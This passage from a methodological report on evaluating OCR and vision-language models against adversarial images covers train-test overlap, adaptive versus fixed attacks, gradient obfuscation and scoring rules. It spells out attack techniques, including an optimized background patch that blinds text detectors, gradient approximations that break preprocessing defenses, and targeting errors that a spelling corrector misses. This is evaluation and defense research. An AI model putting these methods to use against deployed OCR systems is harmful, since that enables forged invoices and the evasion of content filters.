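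These checks are good evidence against the gain being a fluke, or being one that any model would have got from the same data. They do not show whether the model can read new families. A method that is better at learning dots, lines and blended scenes will score higher on a test full of them, whatever the random seed or the starting model. A confidence interval computed by resampling AdvSpot's images also does not account for changes in the mix of types. If the five types made up a tenth of the examples instead of about two fifths, and the gain on each group stayed the same, the overall gain would be about 10 points.

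The training data and the test are also linked through Qwen3-VL-235B, the large model that both screened the training images and drafted AdvSpot's questions. Cao and colleagues' published prompt for drafting those questions describes the task as making training data, so the training questions may well have the same style. ArmorOCR could then have an advantage in understanding the test questions. That advantage is probably small, because it should help on all thirteen types, and the gain on eight of them was only about 5 points.

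AdvSpot's images come from real-world sources, so the large gains on its five types show that a model trained on synthetic disguises can read similar ones that other people made. This may be enough for a company that already knows which tricks its users play.

### VACoT and the images from real use

VACoT raises a different problem, because its developers trained it on real-world adversarial images and also built the test. Xu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and taught it to crop, resize, rotate, flip or denoise an image, or trace its edges, before answering. VACoT scored 55% on AdvOCR, and the base model scored 13%. VACoT answered 62% of the real-world questions correctly and 48% of the synthetic ones.

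The last stage of training used 66,400 difficult examples in four categories, one of which was real-world adversarial images. Since half of AdvOCR also consists of real-world images, the training and test sets could contain the same pictures, near-copies, or different pictures that use the same tricks. Xu and colleagues report no check for any of these. Their appendices cover training settings, example answers and prompts, but not overlap.

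Nothing in the results shows that overlap occurred, and one experiment counts against simple memorization. When Xu and colleagues told VACoT not to use its image operations, its score fell from 55% to 22%. If the model had memorized the answers, it should still have been able to give them. The operations also helped GPT-5-mini, which never had this training. Its score rose from 13% to 23% when the researchers required it to alter the image before answering.

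The same experiment is less reassuring about attacks that appear in both the training and test images. A model could learn in training that one kind of pattern calls for shrinking and another for denoising, then apply this to the same patterns in the test. The score rose from 21% to 55% in the last training stage, which both taught the model to choose its operations and added real-world adversarial images to the training data. Repeating that stage without the real-world images would show how much they contributed.

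VACoT, which trained partly on real-world adversarial images, scored 62% on AdvOCR's real-world half, compared with 44% for ArmorOCR, which trained only on synthetic ones. On the synthetic half, ArmorOCR led by 68% to 48%. Each model was ahead on the half that more closely resembled its training data. The systems differ in many other ways, and each half has only 50 questions, so this is only a reason to check for overlap.

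A test set built by another team can still contain the kinds of images used in training. Another team built HC-Bench, a set of objects and text hidden in AI-generated images, but Xu and colleagues had trained VACoT on AI-generated images and on synthetic images with hidden text. VACoT scored 61.2% on HC-Bench and its base model scored 2.7%, which shows that VACoT's skill carries over to another team's images when they are similar to those it was trained on.

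To check for overlap, an evaluator can compare every test image with the training images, first for exact copies and then for near copies that differ in size, cropping or compression. The evaluator should also compare the transcriptions, since a model may easily guess a slogan it saw in training, even in a new picture. Neither comparison will find different images that use the same trick, so people have to label the attack family of each image in both sets. If the developer will not release the training data, the evaluator can ask for a list of the attack families and settings used, and should say in the results that nobody outside the company has checked the list.

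### A split table to fill in

The evaluator should assign attack families to training, tuning and test sets before the developer generates any images. Assigning them later makes it tempting to call a family "new" because the model happens to do well on it. Families that share a mechanism, such as dots and stars, should go in the same set.

One choice of held-out families may be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to repeat the training with a different family left out each time. If ArmorOCR could still read letters made of dots after training without them, that would be evidence of transfer to a new family. Repeating the full training would take a lot of computation, since its second stage took 18 hours on 128 processors. But the first stage took only 17 hours on 16 processors and produced 17 of the 27 points gained on AdvSpot, so it could be repeated alone. Leaving out each of the five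 main families in turn would take five runs of that stage, half as many as the comparison across random seeds, which used five runs for each of two methods.

The first two rows of the table below are examples filled in from ArmorOCR's results. "Not stated" is a valid entry, and it keeps readers from assuming that an attack family is new when nobody has said so. The evaluator should add a row for each family and, if a set comes from another team, also sort its images by family.

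| Attack family | Settings used in training or tuning | Settings in the test | Who made the test images | Words, fonts or backgrounds shared with training | Separation | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: letters made of dots | Dot size | Dot density; dot color | The developer | Not stated | New settings | 5% → 52% |
| Example: handwriting in AdvSpot | Not stated | Collected images | Unknown people; the developer chose them | Not stated | Unknown | 36.7% → 46.7% |
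| | | Same as in training | | | New images only | |
| | | Different from training | | | New settings | |
| | None | | | | New family | |
| | | | Another team | | Decide for each family | |

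## What hiding the test images from the attacker does and does not show

An evaluator who has withheld some attacks from the developer may also want to hide the test images from the attacker. This improves the test only for some attacks. A universal attack is one pattern meant to work on many images, so the evaluator has to test it on images that were not used to make it. Most other computed attacks are made for one image at a time, and an attacker who cannot see that image, or submit altered versions of it to the system, is weaker than a real attacker.

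### A universal attack needs unseen pages

Websites that sell novels or documents want customers to read the text but not to copy it by running OCR on screenshots. In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) designed a background pattern to prevent this copying. They call the pattern defensive because it protects the text, but it is an attack on the OCR system. The pattern leaves the letters unchanged and repeats a small square patch behind them, so it fits a page or screenshot of any size.

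The patch targets the text detector, the part of an OCR system that finds text before another part reads it. Deng and colleagues optimized it against a detector called CRAFT, which gives each pixel a probability of belonging to text:

minimize over p: average over training pages x of [ L₁(x, p) + λ L₂(x, p) ], with every pixel of p between 1 − ε and 1

The patch is p, white is 1, and ε is 30/255, so the background can darken by up to about 12%. L₁ is the average squared text probability over the page, which is low when CRAFT detects no text. L₂ measures how much CRAFT's internal features for the page differ from its features for the patterned background alone. The constant λ sets the weight of L₂, which is meant to keep the patch from relying too much on CRAFT's particular output. Deng and colleagues also resized the pages at random during the search so that the patch would work on letters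 of different sizes.

The study used 516 screenshots of English web pages and documents to optimize the patch and kept another 80 for the test. On the unseen screenshots, a 30-by-30-pixel patch that darkened the background by 9% on average cut CRAFT's recall (the share of the text it finds) to 3.9% of its normal level. The patch therefore exploited something general about how CRAFT detects text. It also worked on 60 further images with text in six colors, although all the training text was black. Ordinary JPEG compression weakened it somewhat, raising recall to 8.5% of normal at the highest quality and 20.9% at medium quality.

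If Deng and colleagues had scored the patch on the 516 training screenshots, the result could have reflected quirks of those pages, such as their fonts or line spacing. Suppose a patch hides 99% of the text on its training pages but only 80% on new ones. Reporting the 99% figure would overstate the attack's strength and so understate the OCR system's robustness. Deng and colleagues give no score for the training screenshots, so we don't know how large this effect is for their patch.

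Their results have a milder version of the same problem. They compared seven patch sizes on the test screenshots and used the best one for the rest of the paper, so the 3.9% is probably a little too low. The five other sizes of at least 20 pixels left between 5.2% and 6.6% of normal recall, so the choice made little difference. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on a third group of pages.

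The patch also has to work on OCR systems that its makers did not use, because a website's owner cannot know which one someone copying from the site will run. The table shows how much of each detector's normal performance remained. Precision is the share of detected regions that are text.

| System | Recall left, lighter patch (9%) | Recall left, darker patch (12%) | Precision left, lighter patch |
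|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (used to make the patch) | 3% | 0% | 75% |
| EasyOCR | 37% | 17% | 37% |
| PAN++ | 38% | 8% | 78% |
| PSENet | 55% | 30% | 79% |
| DBNet | 83% | 68% | 23% |

The patch was much weaker on every system except CRAFT. EasyOCR uses CRAFT as its detector, so it is not a fully independent test. (For PAN++ with the lighter patch, another table in the paper gives 8% instead of 38%.) DBNet still found most of the text but also marked large areas of background as text. Deng and colleagues tried two commercial services, Aliyun and Baidu, on a few example images. Both services located most of the characters but misspelled many words, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the patch protects text from commercial OCR.

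A fair test of a universal attack includes both pages and systems hidden from the attacker. But the DBNet result is weak evidence of how robust DBNet is, because nobody optimized the patch against it.

### Why a fixed set gives only an upper bound

A fixed set is a test set whose images were finished before the evaluator chose the system to test. The opposite is an adaptive attack, which somebody designs or optimizes against the particular system, knowing how it defends itself. The quantity that matters for security is worst-case accuracy, the share of pages that the system reads correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model:

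A_worst = (1/n) × sum over pages i of [ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1{f(x′) = yᵢ} ]

Here f is the OCR system, xᵢ a page, yᵢ its true text and S(xᵢ) the set of all altered versions that the threat model allows. The term 1{…} is 1 if the system reads the altered page correctly and 0 if it does not, so a page counts only if the system reads every allowed version. A fixed set contains one version of each page, zᵢ, and its accuracy is:

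A_fixed = (1/n) × sum over pages i of 1{f(zᵢ) = yᵢ}

Since zᵢ is one of the versions in S(xᵢ), it follows that:

A_worst ≤ A_fixed

If the system misreads zᵢ, the page counts as a failure in both formulas. If it reads zᵢ correctly, it may still misread some other version of the page, and the fixed set cannot show whether such a version exists. A system that scores 90% on a fixed set could therefore have a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 0% to 90%.

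The same reasoning applies to an adaptive attack, which also tries only some of the allowed versions. Suppose a system fails on 10 of 100 pages with the fixed images and on 40 under an adaptive attack, and that 6 pages fail both times. The system has failed on 44 different pages, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 56%, lower than its accuracy on either test alone.

The inequality holds only when both accuracies are for the same pages and the same threat model. A system that scores 40% on pages chosen for their unusually difficult text may still have a worst-case accuracy above 40% on ordinary invoices.

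More random testing does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker searching for one might find it quickly. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate average accuracy but not worst-case accuracy, which depends on the single most damaging version of each page.

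In practice, attackers nearly always have the image, because they either start with it, as when forging an invoice, or choose its words themselves, as when disguising a slogan. Keeping the test pages secret therefore removes an advantage that attackers would have in real use. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense may rely on a secret, such as an encryption key, if its owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Secret test pages do not qualify because they are not part of the deployed system.

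The same gap exists in a simpler form for readable disguises. For example, ArmorOCR's accuracy on AdvSpot's stylized letters was less than half its overall score. A person who tries several disguises on the system and keeps the one that works will see accuracy closer to the lower figure, even without any optimization.

### How a system can pass a fixed set and fail an adaptive attack

Many attacks use the gradient of the model's error to find damaging images. If something in the system blocks the gradient, these attacks produce nearly harmless images even though damaging ones exist, and the model can easily pass a fixed test set made from those harmless images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes such a model as obscure to the attacker without being robust. The paper uses attacks that need no gradient to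 cut the accuracy of several published defenses to near zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses for image classifiers from one leading conference. Seven relied on blocked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits the defenders had set.

One of the defenses replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a reported accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the model but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so the encoding had made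 the model less robust, though it had appeared to make it much more robust.

Input preprocessing can have the same effect. Another defense cleaned each photograph before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression or by rebuilding it from patches of clean images. Its strongest versions kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, but its output looks much like its input, so the attacker can pretend that it changes nothing when computing the gradient:

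∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Here g is the preprocessing and f is the classifier. The attacker still runs the real g on every image and ignores it only when working out how to change the pixels. The approximation is rough, but over many steps it moves the image in a useful direction. Using this method, and averaging over the random steps, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest version of the defense to 0%.

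Ordinary OCR software contains the same kinds of steps. The JPEG step in DeepSeek-OCR's test pipeline and TrOCR's original image preparation both block gradients, although neither is meant as a defense.

Preprocessing sometimes gives real protection. OCRopus turns each pixel black or white. If a page is already only black and white and the threshold is halfway between them, a change of 8/255 cannot push any pixel across it, so no attack within that limit can succeed. But scanned and on-screen letters usually have gray edges, and a small change can flip the pixels closest to the threshold. An adaptive attack would concentrate on those pixels, while most of the changes in an image made for another system would fall where they have no effect.

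Randomness can also make a defense look stronger than it is. One of the nine defenses resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and borders, and accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Tests of VLMs that generate words partly at random need a similar approach, because an image that works once may fail on the next run.

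A system can also depend on attacks behaving in a familiar way. Suppose an OCR system includes a spelling corrector. If an attack that aims for any misreading turns "hire" into "hjre", the corrector restores the word and the system looks robust. An attacker who knows about the corrector aims for "fire" instead, which the corrector leaves unchanged because it is a real word.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found this weakness in a recent group of defenses for image classifiers. These defenses give every real class a dummy partner. During training, the model learns to put altered pictures of cats in the "dummy cat" class, and in use it reports "dummy cat" as "cat". A standard attack tries to satisfy this condition:

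z_y < max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

Here z_y is the model's score for the correct class and the other zᵢ are its scores for all the other classes. The easiest way to satisfy the condition is to raise the score of the dummy partner, but the model then still gives the right answer. Yu and colleagues changed the goal so that some other class has to beat both:

max(z_y, z_dummy) < max over all other classes i of zᵢ

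On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one such defense had 58.61% accuracy under the usual collection of attacks, which took 4,900 steps. Its accuracy was 32.01% under the new attack with 100 steps and 29.52% with 1,000. The other two defenses tested also did worse under the new attack. The usual attacks had failed because they optimized the wrong objective, so running them for longer would probably have helped little.

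### Standard attacks and tailored ones

That usual collection is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because researchers often chose poor settings when they attacked their own defenses. AutoAttack runs four attacks that the user does not need to tune, and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

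Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Instead of keeping one step size throughout, they start with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and continue from the best image found so far. One uses the usual measure of error, and the other fixes a flaw in it. When a classifier is almost 100% confident, the gradient of the usual measure can round to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000, which changes none of its answers. The replacement uses a ratio:

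−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the trick no longer works. The version in AutoAttack targets chosen wrong classes and uses a slightly different formula. The third attack looks for the smallest damaging change. The fourth makes random changes and needs only the model's scores, not a gradient.

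Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than in the original paper, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the difference was 0.03 points. The variety of attacks was important, since one model was still 89.48% accurate under the first attack but 0% under two of the others.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Researchers still use it widely, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). AutoAttack was built for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. OCR evaluators can copy its design by running several different attacks and counting a page as failed if any one succeeds, but they would have to adapt the attacks to systems that return strings.

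Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no automatic tool can replace an attack tailored to the defense. They examined 13 recent defenses and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them without needing new techniques, although most of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. In many cases, the developers had taken an attack that defeated an earlier defense and had not adapted it to their own.

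Another common fault was an attack that optimized the wrong quantity, so that even a perfect search could miss the damaging images. OCR attacks can easily have this fault. Sun and colleagues' attack searches for the page whose transcript differs most from the original. On an invoice, a page with garbled footnotes would score higher than one on which only the total has changed, even if the changed total is the real danger. An evaluator worried about totals should make the attack target errors in the total.

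In tests on language models, too, defenses that did well against fixed attacks often failed against attackers who could adapt, as reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Zero successes on nine pages

An adaptive attack that fails can also be weak evidence. The text-only attack by Sun and colleagues, for example, succeeded on none of its nine pilot pages. If the attack's true success rate is p and the pages are independent, the chance of nine failures in a row is (1 − p)⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

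p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%

This is a one-sided 95% bound. Even if the attack never succeeds in the test, it might work on more than a quarter of similar pages. An evaluator would need 59 pages without a success to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

These bounds also apply only to this attack, with its budget of 181 queries per page. DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, so an attacker could use gradients, but Sun and colleagues have not measured how much damage such an attack would do.

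The result also depends on the threshold. The attack greatly changed the output on some demonstration pages, which the team left out of the formal count. In one case, an attack meant to make the model produce a chosen phrase failed to do so, but it shortened the transcript from 4,182 characters to 1,151. In the formal runs on Chinese pages, which also aimed for chosen text, the output did not change. Sun and colleagues plot the success rate at every threshold to show how much the 0% depends on the strict threshold. They say the pilot shows that their method can run from start to finish, but not yet how well the attack works.

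### The case for each kind of test

Fixed sets are better for comparing systems. Every system gets the same images, so a difference in scores cannot come from one attacker having worked harder than another. Another team can repeat the test later without access to the model's weights, which matters because many of the best OCR systems are closed. Fixed sets can also include images made by people, such as those in AdvSpot, that small pixel changes would never produce.

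Adaptive attacks are better for judging security, but their results depend on the skill of whoever runs them. One model that Croce and Hein tested had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5% without any change to the model. If two developers attack their own systems and report accuracies of 50% and 40%, the second system may be weaker, or its developer may be a better attacker.

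The test's dependence on the attacker's skill matters mainly when an attack fails, because anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the saved image through the system.

Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. The record of broken defenses supports their view for claims about security. But the argument is weaker when the buyer is mainly concerned about people who post mirrored text or copy a trick they saw online. These people may never study the system, so a good fixed set of real disguises probably predicts their success better than a gradient attack would.

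Researchers also disagree about how much effort to allow an attacker. Athalye and colleagues see little sense in a limit below several thousand steps, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one is no less of a threat. Sun and colleagues set a strict query limit because online services charge for queries and restrict their number. A limit is reasonable for a closed service if the service enforces it, but once the weights are public, an attacker can run the model as often as they like. Even for a closed service, 181 queries is a small budget for someone trying to forge a valuable invoice.

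### A procedure that uses both

1. Finish the system, including its preprocessing and any spelling correction, and write down the threat model. If the developer changes the system later, the adaptive attack has to be redone.
2. Run the fixed set and record the result for each page.
3. For a universal attack, use one group of pages to optimize the pattern, another to choose its settings and a third for the score. Report the score on the first group as well, so that readers can see the gap.
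4. Attack the same source pages adaptively. Give the attacker the pages, the complete system and, where possible, the weights. Include at least one attack that uses gradients, one that does not, and one designed around whatever the system does to protect itself. The attacker may also start from the images in the fixed set.
5. Count a page as failed if any allowed version defeats the system, including the version in the fixed set. Averaging the attacks would hide the fact that different attacks succeed on different pages.
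6. Look for the signs of a weak attack listed below, and repair the attack before reporting its score.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One large gradient step does more damage than many small ones | A longer search should find something at least as good | Step size; whether the search gets stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one with full access | An attacker with full access could use the same method | Preprocessing that blocks the gradient |
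| Random changes succeed where the optimized attack fails | The optimized attack is missing easy failures | The quantity it optimizes |
| A larger limit on pixel changes does not help the attack | Everything the smaller limit allows is still allowed | Whether the attack uses the extra room |
| Some pages survive with no limit at all | The attacker could replace the page with different text | The success rule; errors in the code |
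| Accuracy is still falling when the attack stops | The search has not finished | More steps or new starting points |

The first five signs come from the work of Athalye and colleagues. Some of them were visible in a defense called Sabre before anyone broke it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that Sabre was more accurate after 100 steps of PGD than after a single step. Sabre's original evaluation also gave an older defense an accuracy of 30%, when the established figure was above 90%. This suggests that evaluators should reproduce a known result on an old system before testing a new one. Correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break it.

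An attack that shows none of these signs may still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although they do not cover every case of blocked gradients. The evaluator should therefore report the adaptive score as an upper bound, along with the attacks used, the number of steps or queries, and the time spent designing them. RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defenses for image classifiers, lists each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). An OCR ranking could likewise list a fixed-set score that stays comparable next to a score that falls whenever somebody finds a better attack.

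## Scoring the test and reading the results

Fixed-set and adaptive scores both depend on the rule for deciding whether an output is correct. The same output can be correct under one reasonable rule and wrong under another, so readers need to know the rule to interpret a percentage.

### One invoice total under four rules

Suppose an invoice total is 150.00, and an attacker alters the image to make the OCR system return 15.00. The table shows scores for seven possible outputs. Exact match requires the true text and nothing else, while substring match accepts any output that contains it. CER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the true text's length of six characters. The last two columns use the rule from Sun and colleagues, under which an attack succeeds if the output is not empty and its similarity to the clean output, ρ, is 0.05 or less.

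| Output | Exact match | Substring match | CER | ρ | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150.00 | Right | Right | 0% | 1.00 | No |
| The total is 150.00. | Wrong | Right | 233% | 0.46 | No |
| 110.00 120.00 130.00 140.00 150.00 160.00 | Wrong | Right | 583% | 0.26 | No |
| 1150.00 | Wrong | Right | 17% | 0.92 | No |
| 15.00 | Wrong | Wrong | 17% | 0.91 | No |
| (empty) | Wrong | Wrong | 100% | 0.00 | No |
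| I can't read the total | Wrong | Wrong | 367% | 0.00 | Yes |

Every rule goes wrong somewhere. Exact match rejects a correct sentence. Substring match accepts a long list that includes the answer by accident, and also accepts 1150.00, which is too high by 1,000. CER gives the attacker's chosen total a much better score than the correct sentence. The similarity rule records only one success, the refusal, which is probably the least harmful of the wrong outputs because it tells someone to check the invoice. (With a full stop at the end, the refusal's similarity would be 0.07, and the attack would count as a failure.)

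For a single field, it is best to ask for the answer in a fixed format, extract the value and require an exact match. For a whole page, the evaluator can report character error rate (CER) together with accuracy on the fields that matter. If the test uses substring matching, it should at least reject matches inside a longer number or word and limit output length.

Most evaluators also normalize the text before comparing it. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* converts answers to lowercase and removes punctuation except decimal points and currency symbols. This sensibly treats "1,150.00" and "1150.00" as equal, but it would turn the European amount "150,00" into "15000".

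A language model can judge answers that differ only in wording. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* uses GPT-4o when exact match fails, and human reviewers agreed with 364 of its 367 judgments. Evaluators who use a judge should run a similar check, since a judge that overlooks small differences could miss the errors an attacker wants to cause.

### Blanks, refusals and partial credit

The threat model determines whether a blank or a refusal is a good result for the attacker. An attacker who wants to get a banned slogan past a content filter succeeds completely if the filter returns "no text in this image", but one who wants to change the payment on an invoice fails if the system returns the same output. The report should therefore count correct readings, wrong readings, blanks and refusals separately.

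Small choices in counting refusals can change the conclusion. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested seven models on printed codes too small to read. Its first rule classed an answer as confident if the model described the code as legible or rated its confidence at 70 or higher. By this rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered confidently 98% of the time. But when the researchers counted only claims to have read the code, none of the seven models qualified as overconfident by their standard. The two models had presumably been confident that the codes were unreadable.

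A program that returns no text can also get a better error rate than one that tries to read the image. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates, which work like CER but count words, on a set of images with hidden content. GPT-6 Astra scored 120%, Claude Opus 5 167% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 190%, all worse than the 100% that a program returning nothing would score.

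Partial credit has the opposite fault, because it rewards guessing. İncidelen and colleagues scored the softly shaded texts both by exact match and by similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked for all the text, Gemini 3.6 Flash read none of the shaded texts and had an average similarity of 0.001. When told that each image contained two texts, it read only 2 of the 300 correctly, but its similarity rose to 0.320. Most of the models' extra answers were unrelated to the real text. On the shrunken images, where nobody could read the outlined text, Gemini still scored 0.117 on it. A similarity score therefore needs a baseline from images that contain no readable text.

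### Separating the attack's objective from the score

An attack searches for the image that scores best on its objective, so a good score may reflect a quirk of the measure. For example, ρ falls when a system repeats the correct transcript, although no information is lost. The attack also compares each output with the system's own clean output. If the system misreads a word on the clean page but reads it correctly on the altered page, ρ falls even though the transcript has improved. Sun and colleagues avoid this by computing the final CER against the true text.

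When OCR outputs vary between runs, an attacker who keeps the best of many attempts will tend to keep one that succeeded partly by chance. The evaluator should run OCR on the saved image again and score the new output.

Developers can make the same mistake in training. ArmorOCR's second training stage rewarded any answer that contained the correct text, the same rule AdvSpot uses for scoring. Training this way somewhat encourages longer answers. The effect was probably modest, since accuracy fell only from 57.1% to 53.7% when Cao and colleagues left out that reward, and some of that difference may reflect real skill. Similarly, Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B to reward VACoT during training and a version of the same model to judge its answers on AdvOCR. Rescoring the saved outputs with exact match or an unrelated judge would show whether either choice mattered.

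Any single threshold for success is also partly arbitrary. In the invoice table, a threshold of 0.05 gives one success, 0.30 gives two by adding the list, and 0.50 gives three, one of which is the correct sentence. The attacker's chosen total counts as a success only if the threshold is above 0.91. A graph of the success rate at every threshold shows how much the result depends on the choice. Because a loose threshold will count ordinary variation as success, the graph should also include one curve for random changes of the same size and another for repeated runs on the clean image.

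In this example, no similarity threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones, because the correct sentence is less similar to the clean output than either wrong total is. When one field matters most, the evaluator should score that field directly.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose an evaluator runs four attacks on the same 100 images, and each attack defeats 25 of them. Average accuracy is 75%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of images read correctly under every attack, depends on which images each attack defeats:

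| Overlap between the attacks | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four defeat the same 25 images | 75% | 75% |
| The attacks succeed independently | 75% | about 32% (0.75⁴) |
| Each defeats a different 25 images | 75% | 0% |

More generally, if attack k defeats a share qₖ of the images, then:

max(0, 1 − sum of all qₖ) ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ 1 − largest qₖ

A reader who has only each attack's success rate can work out these limits but not the actual figure, so the evaluator should publish the result for every image under every attack.

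Adding weak attacks raises average accuracy. A fifth attack that causes no errors would lift it from 75% to 80% but leave worst-case accuracy unchanged. The average is still useful when people choose attacks without studying the system, provided the evaluator weights each attack by how often people use it.

Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 25.8% across the five disguises in the matched pairs but scored only 2% on mirrored text. If the same 100 texts had appeared in all five disguises, its worst-case accuracy would have been at most 2%.

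Xu and colleagues' five-attempt score counts a question as correct if any attempt succeeds, so it measures what a model can sometimes do. A stricter score, better suited to security, would require all five attempts to succeed. A model that reads an image correctly 80% of the time, independently on each run, has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The number of attempts can also change the ranking. On AdvOCR, Qwen3-VL-plus led Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision 24% to 17% with one attempt but trailed it 29% to 30% with five.

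### OCR-Robust and its retention measures

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* introduced OCR-Robust in June 2026, a benchmark that measures how much accuracy systems keep when images are degraded. It has 812 questions, of which 482 are about documents, receipts, signs and similar images, and 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Each image appears in a clean version and 15 degraded ones, made by applying glass blur, motion blur, warping, shifted colors and snow at three strengths each. The paper tests 18 systems on the benchmark.

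They use two retention measures and a combined index. Here A₀ is accuracy on the clean images and A_c is accuracy under condition c:

Relative corruption retention (RCR) = average over c of min(A_c / A₀, 1)

Worst-case retention (WCR) = (lowest A_c) / A₀

Corruption robustness index (CRI) = cube root of (A₀ × RCR × WCR)

The table shows results for five of the systems on charts, tables and diagrams. The fifth column is clean accuracy multiplied by WCR, which gives accuracy in the worst condition.

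| System | Clean accuracy | RCR | WCR | Accuracy in the worst condition | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 61.5% | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.876 | 0.717 | 51.5% | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 48.8% | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.4% | 0.921 | 0.632 | 31.2% | 0.660 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 0.805 | 21.2% | 0.593 |

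The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, has the highest clean accuracy of all 18 systems on these images. It leads Gemini 3 Flash by 7 points on clean images but trails it by 13 in the worst condition. Systems are also less robust on charts and tables, where average WCR was 0.676, than on documents, where it was 0.826.

Retention can make a weak system look strong. The combination of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and GPT-5.1 has the highest RCR in the table only because it had little accuracy to lose. It can also make an improvement look like a setback. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its WCR on charts and tables fell from 0.632 to 0.594, and they concluded that this kind of prompt does not reliably improve worst-case robustness. But clean accuracy rose to 76.1%, enough to raise accuracy in the worst condition from 31% to 45% despite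 the lower WCR.

WCR also differs from worst-case accuracy, as defined above, because it is based on the worst condition for the whole set rather than for each image. In the example with four attacks, if the system read all the clean images correctly, WCR would be 0.75 in every row, even where worst-case accuracy is 0%.

Questions that a model can answer without seeing the image inflate retention further, because the model can still answer them however blurred the image is. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of OCR-Robust's questions correctly from the question alone. For any test that asks questions about images, evaluators should measure how many the model answers correctly without the images.

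OCR-Robust tests visual degradation using conditions chosen in advance and applied with random settings. No attacker searches for damaging changes. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system copes with those conditions, but little evidence of how it handles changes optimized against it.

### General models on AdvSpot

AdvSpot is closer to deliberate disguise, and general models do much worse on it. The table shows accuracy and box overlap (how well the model locates the text) for ArmorOCR and ten general models.

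| Model | Accuracy | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ArmorOCR | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.3% | 58.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.0% | 49.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.2% | 40.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.9% | 64.2% |

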